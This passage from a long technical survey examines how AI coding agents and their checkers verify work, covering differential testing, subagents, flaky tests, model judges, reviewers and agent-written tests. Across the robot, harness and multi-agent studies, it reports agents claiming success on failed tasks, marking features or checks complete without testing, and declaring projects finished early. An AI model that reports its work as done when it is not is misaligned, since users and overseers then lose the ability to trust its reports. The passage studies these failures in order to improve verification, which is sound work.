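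The researchers also built one working setup for each task, and all 51 passed the verifier. This shows that each task is possible, though the verifier could reject a valid setup that differs from theirs. Completing three training steps shows that the software runs, which is all the benchmark requires, but not that it reproduces the paper's results.

### Comparing with a reference program

DeployBench required people to choose an experiment and the expected evidence for every task. When a trusted program already does the same job, an agent can create its own checks by differential testing, which means running both programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Nobody has to work out the right answers in advance, and the agent can try as many inputs as time allows.

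On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds an existing program, a full comparison covers the normal output, the error output, the exit code and any files the program writes. An incomplete comparison can hide a fault. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on gittype, a typing-practice tool, single agents captured the normal and error output together. The combined text matched the original program's, even though the agents' versions sent error messages to the normal output instead of the error output. This difference caused between 56 and 75 hidden tests to fail in each run.

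The choice of test inputs also matters. A single agent worked for 20 hours on rebuilding delta, a tool for displaying differences between files. When it compared how its version and the original displayed merge conflicts, it mostly used the examples supplied with the task, which contained one ordinary conflict. Its program passed five of the 20 hidden tests for this feature, which included empty sections and missing end markers. A program built with subagents passed 18.

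Most projects have no second program to compare with, but an earlier version can serve as the reference for behaviour that should stay the same. If the shop's main agent had requested the product list from both the old and the new website, it would have seen the changed prices. The old website could not help check ordering, because it had no such feature. A reference program can also have bugs, and a new program that reproduces them will pass the comparison.

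### More agents or more checking

On atlas, subagents scored 77% and a single agent scored 47%. Lyu and colleagues wanted to know whether the difference came from having more agents or from checking more. In one short extra instruction, they told a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to run every command and option of the reference program and record the results before writing any code, and to check its own program against all of those results before finishing.

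That agent reached 75% on atlas. A run cost about $2 on average for the plain single agent, $4 with the instruction and $31 with subagents. The subagents had mostly been checking as well. In ten runs on atlas and four other hard tasks, the main agents started 151 subagents, none of which wrote any of the final program.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks with two later models from the same family. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed and the change in percentage points.

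| Model | Single agent's score | Change with subagents | Change with the instruction | Minutes before the single agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 | 67 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction recovered most of the average gain from subagents, but much of that came from a few tasks. The median gain across the 15 scored tasks was 1.3 points. Scores rose by 12 points or more on five tasks and fell by 17 points on one.

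The instruction made little difference for the newer models, probably for different reasons. GPT-6 Sol ran hardly any more comparisons when told to, so its result is weak evidence on whether more checking would have helped. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping. As a single agent, it passed 88% of the tests on atlas, and subagents added only two points. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it may already check about as much as the tasks need. Subagents could also lower the score. On quinn, a networking library, one subagent added a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds, and the score was 68%, compared with 97% for the single agent.

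Models from more than one company stop early. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, working alone on atlas, stopped after an hour at 82%. It reached 91% when the researchers kept it working for four hours, and about the same when they told it to probe the reference program first. Each result comes from a single run.

However, such an instruction does not reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped just as early under dsh, an agent program from DeepSeek, and the same instruction did not raise its overall score there. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which have no reference program, the researchers instead told the agent to check every example in the written specification. With that instruction, it scored lower than the plain single agent on all four.

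In one small experiment, subagents gave no advantage once the agents had better checks. The task was sqlparse, a Python library for reading database queries. The researchers put 93 of its 461 hidden tests in the agents' folder and scored the results on the other 368. A single agent reached 87%, and two runs with subagents reached 86% and 87%. Without the visible tests, single agents had averaged 72% and runs with subagents 82%.

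Lyu and colleagues found that subagents added one to five points on randomly drawn tasks, which include many easier programs, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same kind on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average, so one good run with subagents is weak evidence that they helped.

### Tests lost despite a re-check

An agent that keeps working can also break what it has finished. Lyu and colleagues examined 12 long runs in which the main agent had to use subagents heavily. The main agents made 1,678 edits to shared code, meaning files that several features use. After 85% of those edits, an agent reran the reference program before the next saved copy of the work, which came at most ten minutes later. Yet in each of 30 intervals between saved copies, at least five passing tests began to fail and kept failing. The runs lost 454 tests this way. In 24 of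 those intervals, only the main agent was writing code.

In 11 of the 30 intervals, an agent re-ran a large stored set of inputs and found no difference while hidden tests were failing, because the inputs did not exercise the broken behaviour. Those intervals account for 54% of the lost tests.

In one run on solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language, the main agent added an error check that rejected any text string followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file ends that way, so the compiler began to reject valid programs. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and they passed. The researchers later gave the code to four new sessions. Each wrote its own multi-line inputs, triggered the fault within 4 to 38 minutes and corrected it.

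In 14 of 15 similar breaks in runs with subagents, the agent had tested its edit, but never with an input that the edit now rejected. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend testing with new inputs after integration instead of stored ones. Tests were lost in 4% of intervals after a broad re-check of the last shared edit, 11% after a narrow one and 20% after none. But most of that difference came from one task, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers counted the loss of even one test.

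### Features marked complete too early

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a related problem in work that spans many sessions. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and stored notes. Each new session starts without memory of the earlier ones. According to a summary with the same title, agents in later sessions sometimes saw the existing progress and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features complete without testing them end to end.

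According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, the agents often ran unit tests or sent requests to the server with curl, a command-line tool, but did not check that the feature worked for a user. In the shop, a curl request with the field `quantity` would have succeeded while the page was still sending `qty`.

Anthropic's remedy began with a separate agent, the initializer, which turned the request into a list of features. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), the list was a file with a flag showing whether each feature passed its tests. The initializer also created a progress file and a script for starting the project. Anthropic writes in *Harness design for long-running application development* that a coding agent then built one feature at a time and left notes for the next session.

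The other part of the remedy was Puppeteer, a tool that lets the agent operate a web browser to run end-to-end tests. ZenML credits the combination with letting Claude build production-quality web applications. Because the feature list and the browser tests were introduced together, it is unclear from this account how much each contributed. But the feature list alone would not have solved the problem, because an agent can set a flag after too narrow a check.

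Newer models may need less of this help. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its context limit. The company cleared the model's context to prevent this, and now cites the case as an example of an assumption that can become outdated as models improve. Lyu and colleagues' results with GPT-6.1 Sol also suggest that newer models need less help.

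### Time, setup and flaky tests

Thorough checks take time. Lyu and colleagues left php-src, the source code of the PHP language, out of their 16 hard tasks because running its more than 14,000 tests on every saved copy would have taken impractically long. Browser tests are also slow, because a script first has to start servers, prepare data and log in. Phoenix, in *Put Browser Verification at the End of the Agent Loop*, therefore recommends using them to confirm an implementation that is already stable, and using faster checks to catch errors in intermediate edits.

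Setting up a clean environment takes time and can fail. Wang and colleagues allowed agents between 10 and 60 minutes to set up each project, and many ran out of time or failed. Five tasks needed a custom version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and the models succeeded on only 24% of their attempts at these. Even a working setup can fail unpredictably. mabl's *Reliable builds are the actual unlock* (2026) describes builds at a software-testing company that stopped because a machine lacked Docker, a tool for packaging programs, or because a download failed at random. When its merge queue broke, the company lost a day at a time. Such failures can be false rejects, since the code may be fine.

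The test runner can also cause false rejects. On broot, a file browser, one of Lyu and colleagues' runs got no result for 296 of its 538 tests because the evaluation kept timing out. Re-running those tests raised the run's passes from 234 to 406. On jsonschema, the official test script stopped at the first failure, and removing that setting raised the single agent's score from 57.5% to 92.2%.

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose a suite has n tests, and each fails at random with probability f even when the program is correct. If the failures are independent, all n tests pass with probability (1−f)^n, so the share of good builds that the suite rejects is

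1 − (1−f)^n

If a suite has 2,000 tests and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs, the suite rejects about 18% of good builds. With 10,000 such tests, it rejects 63%. In a merge queue that uses the smaller suite, ten good changes in a row would all pass on the first attempt only about 14% of the time.

Random failures of this kind reject correct and wrong results at the same rate, so they lower t, the share of correct results that pass, and a, the share of wrong results that pass, in the same proportion. A pass is as reliable as before, but the team loses time and correct work.

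The usual response is to rerun a failed test and accept the build if the test passes the second time. A random failure then has to happen twice to reject a good build, so the share of good builds that the 2,000-test suite rejects falls from 18% to about 0.002%. But some real faults are intermittent too, and retries can hide them. Suppose the shop sells the same mug twice when two customers order at the same moment, and a test for this fails in 20% of runs. A single run catches the fault 20% of the time, but allowing one retry reduces that to 4%.

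## Asking a model whether the goal is met

An executable check covers only what somebody chose in advance to test. The shop's ordering feature could pass all six steps and still mishandle an order for more mugs than the shop has, because no step tests that. A model judge starts from the request, so it might cover that case even though nobody wrote a test for it. How well this works depends partly on what the judge can see and do.

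The fault in the shop's order page illustrates the main designs. The page sent the number of mugs as `qty`, but the API expected `quantity`, so an order for two mugs showed the price of one.

| Judge | Evidence | What it can do | What would reveal the `qty` fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that did the work | Its own conversation and files | Anything it could do while working | Trying the page again before reporting success |
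| A second model reading the transcript | A stated condition and the conversation | Only read | Output from a browser test in the conversation |
| A reviewer of the code | The request and the finished files | Read the files and, in some designs, run tests | Comparing the field names in the page and the API |
| An evaluator that operates the program | The request and the running program | Click, type and query the database | Ordering two mugs and checking the total |

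### The agent's own verdict

Robot tasks show how unreliable an agent's judgment of its own work can be. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had two coding agents control simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and inserting a graphics card. The agent had to declare when a task was complete, and a separate program scored the recorded movements without showing the agent the result.

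Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, claimed success in 95% of its attempts, and 26% of those claims were false. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, claimed success in 92% of its attempts, and 22% of those claims were false. Claude Code claimed success in 82% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 71%.

The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again. On the 23 tasks examined, a fresh judge given only the final camera frames that the agent had already received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model in a new conversation, so the agent had the evidence and probably the ability to interpret it. We can't tell from these figures how far to trust the judge when it accepts an attempt, because a judge that rejected every attempt would recognise 100% of false claims.

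Checking each movement did not solve the problem. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object correctly, which agreed with human labels 89% of the time. Telling the agent about failed movements lowered the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of success from 88% to 81%, and retrying the movements automatically lowered it to 75%. But neither change raised the success rate, which was 73% without the checks. A robot can grasp every object correctly and still not finish the task, just as a merged program can fail even when each of its parts passes its own tests.

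Anthropic reports the same weakness in software. Its agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would have found it mediocre, especially in visual design, where no test gives a definite result. A separate model used as the evaluator was also lenient towards work by models, but Anthropic found it much easier to make that evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

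### A second model that reads the transcript

Claude Code's `/goal` command has a second model decide whether the goal is met. The user types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and Claude starts working towards it. At the end of each turn, a small, fast model receives the user's condition together with everything in the conversation up to that point. That model returns one of three verdicts, "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason. After "not yet met", Claude continues with the reason as guidance instead of returning control to the user. The other two verdicts end the goal.

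According to Anthropic's documentation, this evaluator can judge only what has appeared in the conversation, because it doesn't run commands, call tools or read files. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude can prove in the conversation. For example, a condition can require every test in a given folder to pass, since the evaluator can read the results once Claude has run the tests. A good condition also specifies how Claude should prove the result and what must not change along the way, such as other test files.

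An evaluator's verdict can't be much better than the condition it is given. On skeema, the database tool, the agent stopped after passing its own tests, which had never connected to a database. An evaluator given the condition "all tests pass" would probably have read the same output and judged the task finished. The condition "all commands pass tests against a live database" could have sent the agent back to work, because the evaluator would have found no output from such tests. But to write that condition, a user has to know that the agent's tests might not connect to a live database. The evaluator also has to detect any edits the agent made to the code after the last test run.

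With `/goal`, Claude Code evaluates the goal only when a turn ends with no subagent or background command still running, which prevents a verdict on a half-finished merge. By default, after 30 minutes of waiting, it asks the main agent to read the running tasks' output and fix or stop any that are stuck. That would have come too late in the seqtk run, where Kimi Code's main agent handed out the work with 22.5 minutes left.

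Subagents work in separate conversations, so the evaluator normally sees only what they report back. In the CooperBench run, an agent marked a check as complete when it was missing. That report could mislead such an evaluator as easily as it misled the other agent.

A stop hook can make the same decision by running a script. A hook is a command or prompt that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point, and a stop hook runs when the main agent is about to stop. `/goal` is itself a stop hook that asks a model and applies to one session, while an ordinary stop hook is defined in a settings file and applies to every session the file covers.

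Suppose the shop's owner writes a stop hook that builds the website, runs its tests and orders two mugs through a browser. The script runs on the current files, so an old test result or an optimistic report can't affect it. It would catch the `qty` fault whether or not the agent had thought to test the page. But it checks only what the owner put in it, while `/goal` accepts any condition the user can describe. Anthropic's guide to hooks similarly recommends ordinary hooks for rules that must always apply, and hooks that call a model for decisions that need judgment.

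Claude Code can also check the parts of a task separately. A hook-writing guide on Playbooks, a directory of instructions for agents, describes a separate event for when a subagent is about to stop. One script could therefore test a subtask before the subagent reports back, and another could test the merged result.

### A reviewer with access to the code

A reviewer that can open the files doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures how well models do this kind of review. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, gives an agent 20 requests in a row on the same Python project. The agent submits its work on each request when it believes the work is complete, and hidden tests grade the result.

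For the review experiment, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models. They paired each with a correct implementation of the same request, written by the same model in another attempt. All ten models reviewed each of the resulting 2,180 implementations.

The reviewer received the finished code in a fresh, separate container, with nothing in the project's history to identify the author. It could write and run tests, using up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time, but it did not have the hidden tests. It then had to accept the code, reject it or abstain.

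The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, while accepting everything would have been right 50%. The table gives the results for four of the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

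Seven reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, all OpenAI models, were stricter, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct code. They caught more errors mainly because they rejected more code overall. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong code and about 42% of the correct code, so its approval is almost no evidence that code is correct. If 70% of submitted results are correct, about 71% of those GPT-6 Astra accepts will be correct, compared with about 74% of those Opus 5.5 accepts.

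Being able to run the code did not help the reviewers much. They wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews, and restricting the analysis to those reviews changed no rate by more than two percentage points. Most of the tests missed the fault or also failed the correct version. Depending on the reviewer, the tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2–13% of pairs.

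The sample was hard because every wrong implementation had already been submitted as done, usually after passing its author's own tests, and the easiest errors were probably gone. The pairing also limited the sample to requests that the same model sometimes got right. A reviewer would probably catch a larger share of errors in unfinished or untested code. But a final reviewer in an automated system would mostly receive work that an agent has already declared complete, so the sample is fairly realistic for that use. The results also treat the hidden tests as correct, so a reviewer that correctly disagreed with them would be counted as wrong.

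The fresh judge in the robot study may have done so much better because the robot agents had mostly not looked again before claiming success. Many of their failures were visible in a picture, so a judge that looked could catch them.

A model can also be a poor choice to review its own code, even in a new conversation. The three strict reviewers each accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of other models'. They also accepted their own correct code more often than other models' correct code. Since nothing identified the author, one possible explanation is that a model misinterprets a request the same way when writing code and when reviewing it. The difference was smaller for Opus 5.5, which accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'.

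### An evaluator that operates the program

In Anthropic's harness of March 2026, a planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then built the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. After each sprint, an evaluator operated the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, and tested its pages, API and database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed account of the problems.

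The specification was deliberately general, so the two agents had to agree on what "done" meant before the generator wrote any code. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator asked for changes until both accepted a "sprint contract". The contract for one sprint, on the level editor of a game-making program, listed 27 criteria, which gave the evaluator specific behaviour to try.

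Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on that game-making program, using Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's version looked reasonable at first, but the characters did not respond to any input. The code that connected their definitions to the running game was broken. In the harness's version, the game was playable, although characters sometimes overlapped with platforms and one wall was too high to jump over. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. This comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the planner had also expanded the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features.

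The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. In early runs it found real problems, then decided they were not serious and approved the work. It also tried only the obvious paths through the program. The developer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds the grading was reasonable, but the evaluator still missed bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

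With the newer Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The harness built a music production program in about four hours, for $124. The evaluator praised the design but reported that users could not drag audio clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. After another round of work, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound. A build check or a screenshot could easily have missed these faults, because the features looked complete. But the evaluator could not hear the music, so it was little help in judging how the program sounded.

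Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do the task reliably alone. Some work that had needed checking with Opus 4.5 no longer needed it with Opus 4.6, and for that work the evaluator only added expense.

### Judges and coded checks on the same work

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) compared both methods with human verdicts. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, such as browsers and spreadsheets. Each task comes with coded verifiers that read the application's own data, such as a saved document or a browser's database. The model judge worked from a record of the agent's actions. For each requirement, it examined screenshots from the steps it judged most likely to contain evidence, and it could request more.

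The researchers gave the coded verifiers and the model judge the same checklist for 120 completed tasks. The verifiers agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed with it on 95. Many of the judge's errors involved details that are hard to see. An agent might type two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. The result looks almost right on the screen, but the saved data shows the difference.

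The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the verifiers agreed with the annotators on 97% of items and the judge agreed with them on 92%. Tasks in the benchmark average about seven items, and one wrong item can change the verdict on the whole task. The same problem would affect a judge of any parent goal with many requirements.

However, the verifiers had already been corrected on similar tasks. Wei and colleagues first ran them on 450 simple practice tasks and compared the results with a model evaluator's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The verifier was at fault in 76 of these, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of those. On the same 120 tasks, the verifiers agreed with people 85% of the time before these repairs and 94% afterwards, compared with 79% for the judge. The repairs therefore account for nine of the 15 points in the final gap. Anthropic's experience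 suggests that tuning can improve a judge too, so the original six-point gap may be a fairer comparison of the methods.

The choice of tasks also favoured coded checks. The researchers left out 17 tasks because each had at least one requirement that code couldn't check. For instance, code can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to detect whether the arrow visibly connects them.

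*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's workflow as a series of steps, each with conditions that should hold before and after it, and uses a different kind of checker for each kind of condition. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, handles exact conditions, such as whether data has the required structure. Python scripts handle others, such as whether a web address responds. A model judges the conditions that exist only as ordinary text, and it can read test results to do so.

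In one example, GPT-5.2 tried to repair a bug in Django but fixed a symptom without finding the cause. Tests were still failing, but the agent did not act on them, and the workflow treated the repair as verified. Lean4Agent traced the failure to the verification step. A model then rewrote that step's instructions to make the agent follow the error to its source and run the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded.

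Lean4Agent's largest measured gain was on 50 hard SWE-bench Verified problems, where workflows that passed a logical check of the plan solved 58% and workflows that failed it solved 43%. That check happens before the agent starts, so it tests whether the plan is consistent, not whether the finished work is correct. The gain therefore doesn't show how accurately a model can judge whether the goal is met.

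### Valid results that fixed rules reject

Coded checks can also be wrong when a task has many acceptable outcomes. Suppose a user asks an agent to find an advertisement for a Google Pixel phone and make an offer. A rule that expects one particular advertisement will reject an agent that makes an offer on another suitable phone.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) measured how often such errors occur. It compared experts' verdicts on 1,302 attempts by four models at tasks from five web benchmarks with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules and of 12 model judges. The table shows results for the rules and for two of the judges, both of which read a text version of the final web page.

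| Check | Reliability of a pass | Successful attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The rules rejected 44% of the attempts that the experts considered successful, which made the agents look much worse than they were. But when the rules passed an attempt, they were right more often than any judge. For every 100 successful attempts, the rules accepted 56, along with about 11 failures, while GPT-4o accepted 83, along with about 36 failures. A team might prefer the rules for deciding whether to deliver work to a user, and the judge for finding an agent's successes.

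More evidence did not always make the judge much more accurate. When GPT-4o mini saw just the agent's actions and reasoning, 61% of its passes were correct, and adding both a screenshot and the text of the final page raised this to 62%. Only about 7% of the model's warnings about unwanted side effects were right. These judges are much older than current models, and the experts were also an imperfect standard, since two experts agreed on 89% of the attempts they both reviewed.

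*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, used model judges alongside code and got much better agreement with people. It tested agents on requests that span several simulated services, such as email, calendars and payments. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to her husband's email and arrange a different time for dinner. Code checks that the agent sent one reply in the right email thread. A model judge compares the changes in the database with those made by a reference solution, checking that the agent asked for the intended change, in whatever wording, and made no inappropriate changes elsewhere.

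Another judge checks whether the agent followed instructions about how to work, such as what to confirm before taking an action. Among failed attempts at tasks with such instructions, 31% passed every check of the outcome and the final message but broke an instruction. A script that inspected only the final database would have accepted many of these attempts.

Yang and colleagues had people review the judges' decisions on 200 attempts. Each decision was made by a majority of three votes. They agreed with 97.5% of the decisions on database changes, 92% of those on final messages and all of those on instructions. These people could see a judge's verdict and explanation while they worked, which may have raised agreement. The judges also had written criteria and often a reference solution, whereas the reviewers in BOBA-Bench had to work out which behaviour to test.

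The researchers also used the judges to correct the code, looking for overly strict rules when the database judge disagreed with a coded check. From a sample of these disagreements, a model estimated that the code had wrongly rejected 2.1% of all attempts before the researchers fixed it. About half of all attempts succeeded, so the code had rejected roughly 4% of successful attempts, far below the 44% rejected by the older web benchmarks' rules.

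## Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

Researchers who build a benchmark can test and repair its checks before anyone relies on them. An agent given an ordinary request usually has no such checks, so it writes its own tests and reports success once they pass. These tests are executable checks, but the agent bases both their expected results and the code on its own reading of the request.

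### One misreading in both code and test

Suppose the owner of the shop asks for 10% off orders of more than three mugs. The agent reads this as three or more and writes a function and a test, with prices in pence:

```python
def order_total(quantity, unit_price):
    total = quantity * unit_price
    if quantity >= 3:
        total = total * 9 // 10
    return total

def test_discount():
    assert order_total(2, 1200) == 2400
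    assert order_total(3, 1200) == 3240
```

Three mugs at £12 should cost £36. The function wrongly applies a 10% discount and charges £32.40, but the test also expects £32.40, so it passes. If somebody later corrected the function, the test would fail, and a false accept would become a false reject. Adding a test for five mugs wouldn't help, because the correct rule and the function's rule both give a discount on five.

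*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which the program and its tests are wrong on the same inputs because both follow one interpretation. It adds that an agent can interpret the task correctly and still write inadequate tests. The agent may implement every requirement but test only those it had in mind, so a later change can break the others without failing any test. Such changes are frequent when work is divided, because each merge is one.

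Seeing the code makes the problem worse. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve short Python problems. They kept wrong solutions, excluding the most obvious failures, and asked the same models for tests. They counted a fault as detected only if a test failed on the wrong solution and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the conversation that already held the wrong code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the problem description alone.

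Giving a model both the description and the code was little better than giving it only the code, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code once they could see it. The number of tests doesn't explain the gap. When one prompting method showed Haiku 4.5 the code and had it question its own tests, the model wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description, but they caught fewer faults. In many cases, tests written from the description ran the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code visible. This suggests that a model that has seen the code is more likely to write tests that run the faulty behaviour but record the wrong output as the expected one.

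### Mocks that hide a broken interface

A mock is a stand-in for another component, like the simple database that the shop's API agent tested against. Suppose the shop's server uses Python, and the agent tests its ordering function this way:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def place_order(db, product, quantity):
    return db.save_order(product, quantity)

def test_place_order():
    db = Mock()
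    db.save_order.return_value = 17
    assert place_order(db, "mug", 2) == 17
```

The test passes because the function returns the order number, 17, that the mock supplies. But the database agent again chose a different name, `create_order`, so the first real order fails with an error. The test can't detect this because a plain `Mock` object in Python accepts almost any function name and any arguments. A mock built from the real class rejects names the class doesn't have, but the class has to exist first.

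Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for signs that agents overuse mocks. They analysed about 1.25 million commits made in 2025 in 2,168 repositories that contained settings for a coding agent. Agents added or changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other contributors. Among the commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of those by others.

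The difference was smaller within individual repositories. In the 179 with at least 50 agent commits, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others. In the 282 with fewer agent commits, they were 27% and 24%, a difference that Hora and Robbes classify as negligible. Some commits not attributed to an agent may also contain agents' work. The study therefore suggests that agents tend to use mocks modestly more often. It can't show how much harm this does, because nobody checked whether the mocks matched the real components.

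### How often an agent's own check is right

An agent usually keeps changing its work after a check, so a grade for the final result doesn't show whether the check was right. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, solved this by going back to the first complete solution in each run. They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 command-line tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark. All the models used the same simple agent program, which didn't tell them to check their finished work.

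Three language models read the log of each run and marked the action that first gave the agent a solution it could submit. They also recorded whether the agent then checked this solution and whether the check exposed an error. The researchers started a fresh copy of the task, repeated the agent's recorded commands through the marked action, and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result. The replay produced a usable grade in 98% of cases. This gave the researchers both the agent's verdict and the correct verdict on each first solution.

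In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its first complete proof was wrong. The agent compiled the file, saw from the error message which step had failed, rewrote that step and compiled again without an error. The study counts this run as an error detected and repaired. In this study, a check is any action that gathers evidence about the solution, such as compiling it, inspecting a file or running a test that the agent wrote.

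Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks detected only 61% of wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. When an agent detected an error, it ended with a correct solution 49% of the time. Like nearly all of these agents, the single agents that stopped early on tasks such as skeema had checked something before they stopped.

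The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | First solutions correct | Wrong first solutions detected | Passes that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

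The small Qwen model caught a larger share of its own wrong solutions than GPT-5.5 did, but the solutions that passed its checks were much less likely to be correct, because most of its solutions were wrong. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors, though they were harder for its own checks to find. Iyengar found the same pattern in short programming problems.

The averages also fit the reliability formula. The checks passed 90% of correct first solutions, so t is 0.90. They failed to detect 39% of wrong ones, so a is about 0.39. For 52% of passes to be right, p, the share of first solutions that were correct, has to be about 31%, and the replays gave 32%. If the same check ran on work that was correct 90% of the time, the result would be

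reliability = 0.9 × 0.90 / (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.39) ≈ 95%

This estimate is approximate because it combines averages over ten models and assumes that t and a would stay the same as the work improved, which the table makes doubtful. GPT-5.5's own rates give 94%, so the estimate doesn't depend much on that assumption. An agent's own check can therefore be a fair guide on easy subtasks and close to chance on hard ones.

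The study's labels are a weak point. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three labelling models got all their labels right only 77% to 87% of the time, although the study used their majority verdict. The results might also differ for agent programs that prescribe a testing procedure.

### Valid tests that miss faults

A test suite can have wrong expected results, or have correct ones but leave most behaviour untested. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured these two problems separately. The researchers gave agents detailed written specifications of 165 command-line applications from ProgramBench and asked them to write a complete test suite for each without seeing the program.

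Validity is the share of an agent's tests that the original program passes. To measure how well the valid tests detect faults, the researchers made an average of 74 mutants of each application. A mutant is a copy with a deliberate fault that breaks one requirement in the specification. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one of the agent's valid tests. The models also wrote programs from the same specifications, and the researchers ran these programs against the benchmark's own tests.

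| Model | Validity of its tests | Mutation score | Benchmark tests passed by its own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Most of the models understood the specifications well enough to write good programs and valid tests. The main problem was that their test suites covered too few situations. For example, in the specification for ast-grep, a code-search tool, one command accepts several files, but one mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault, while Opus 5 used two files and caught it.

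Some tests used the right input but checked too little of the output. In another mutant, requesting a script for the Elvish command shell produced one for a different shell, Zsh. Opus 5's test made that request but checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

A suite with a mutation score of 55% may catch more than 55% of ordinary bugs, because the researchers designed the mutants to be narrow. In the benchmark's own suite, which typically has several hundred tests, 73% of the mutants fail exactly one test, while real faults often break more than one thing. On the other hand, the specifications were far more detailed than the documentation that developers usually write. On 30 projects with extensive documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the researchers' specification and 4.0% with the developers' documentation.

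A high rate of valid tests can also be misleading when an agent accepts a program only if every test passes. If each test has a 94% chance of being valid and the errors are independent, all the tests in a suite of 20 will be valid only 29% of the time. This helps explain why, in Cuadron and Gupta's study, correct human-written code passed whole suites written from a specification in only 30% to 56% of cases.

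### Whether writing tests improves the work

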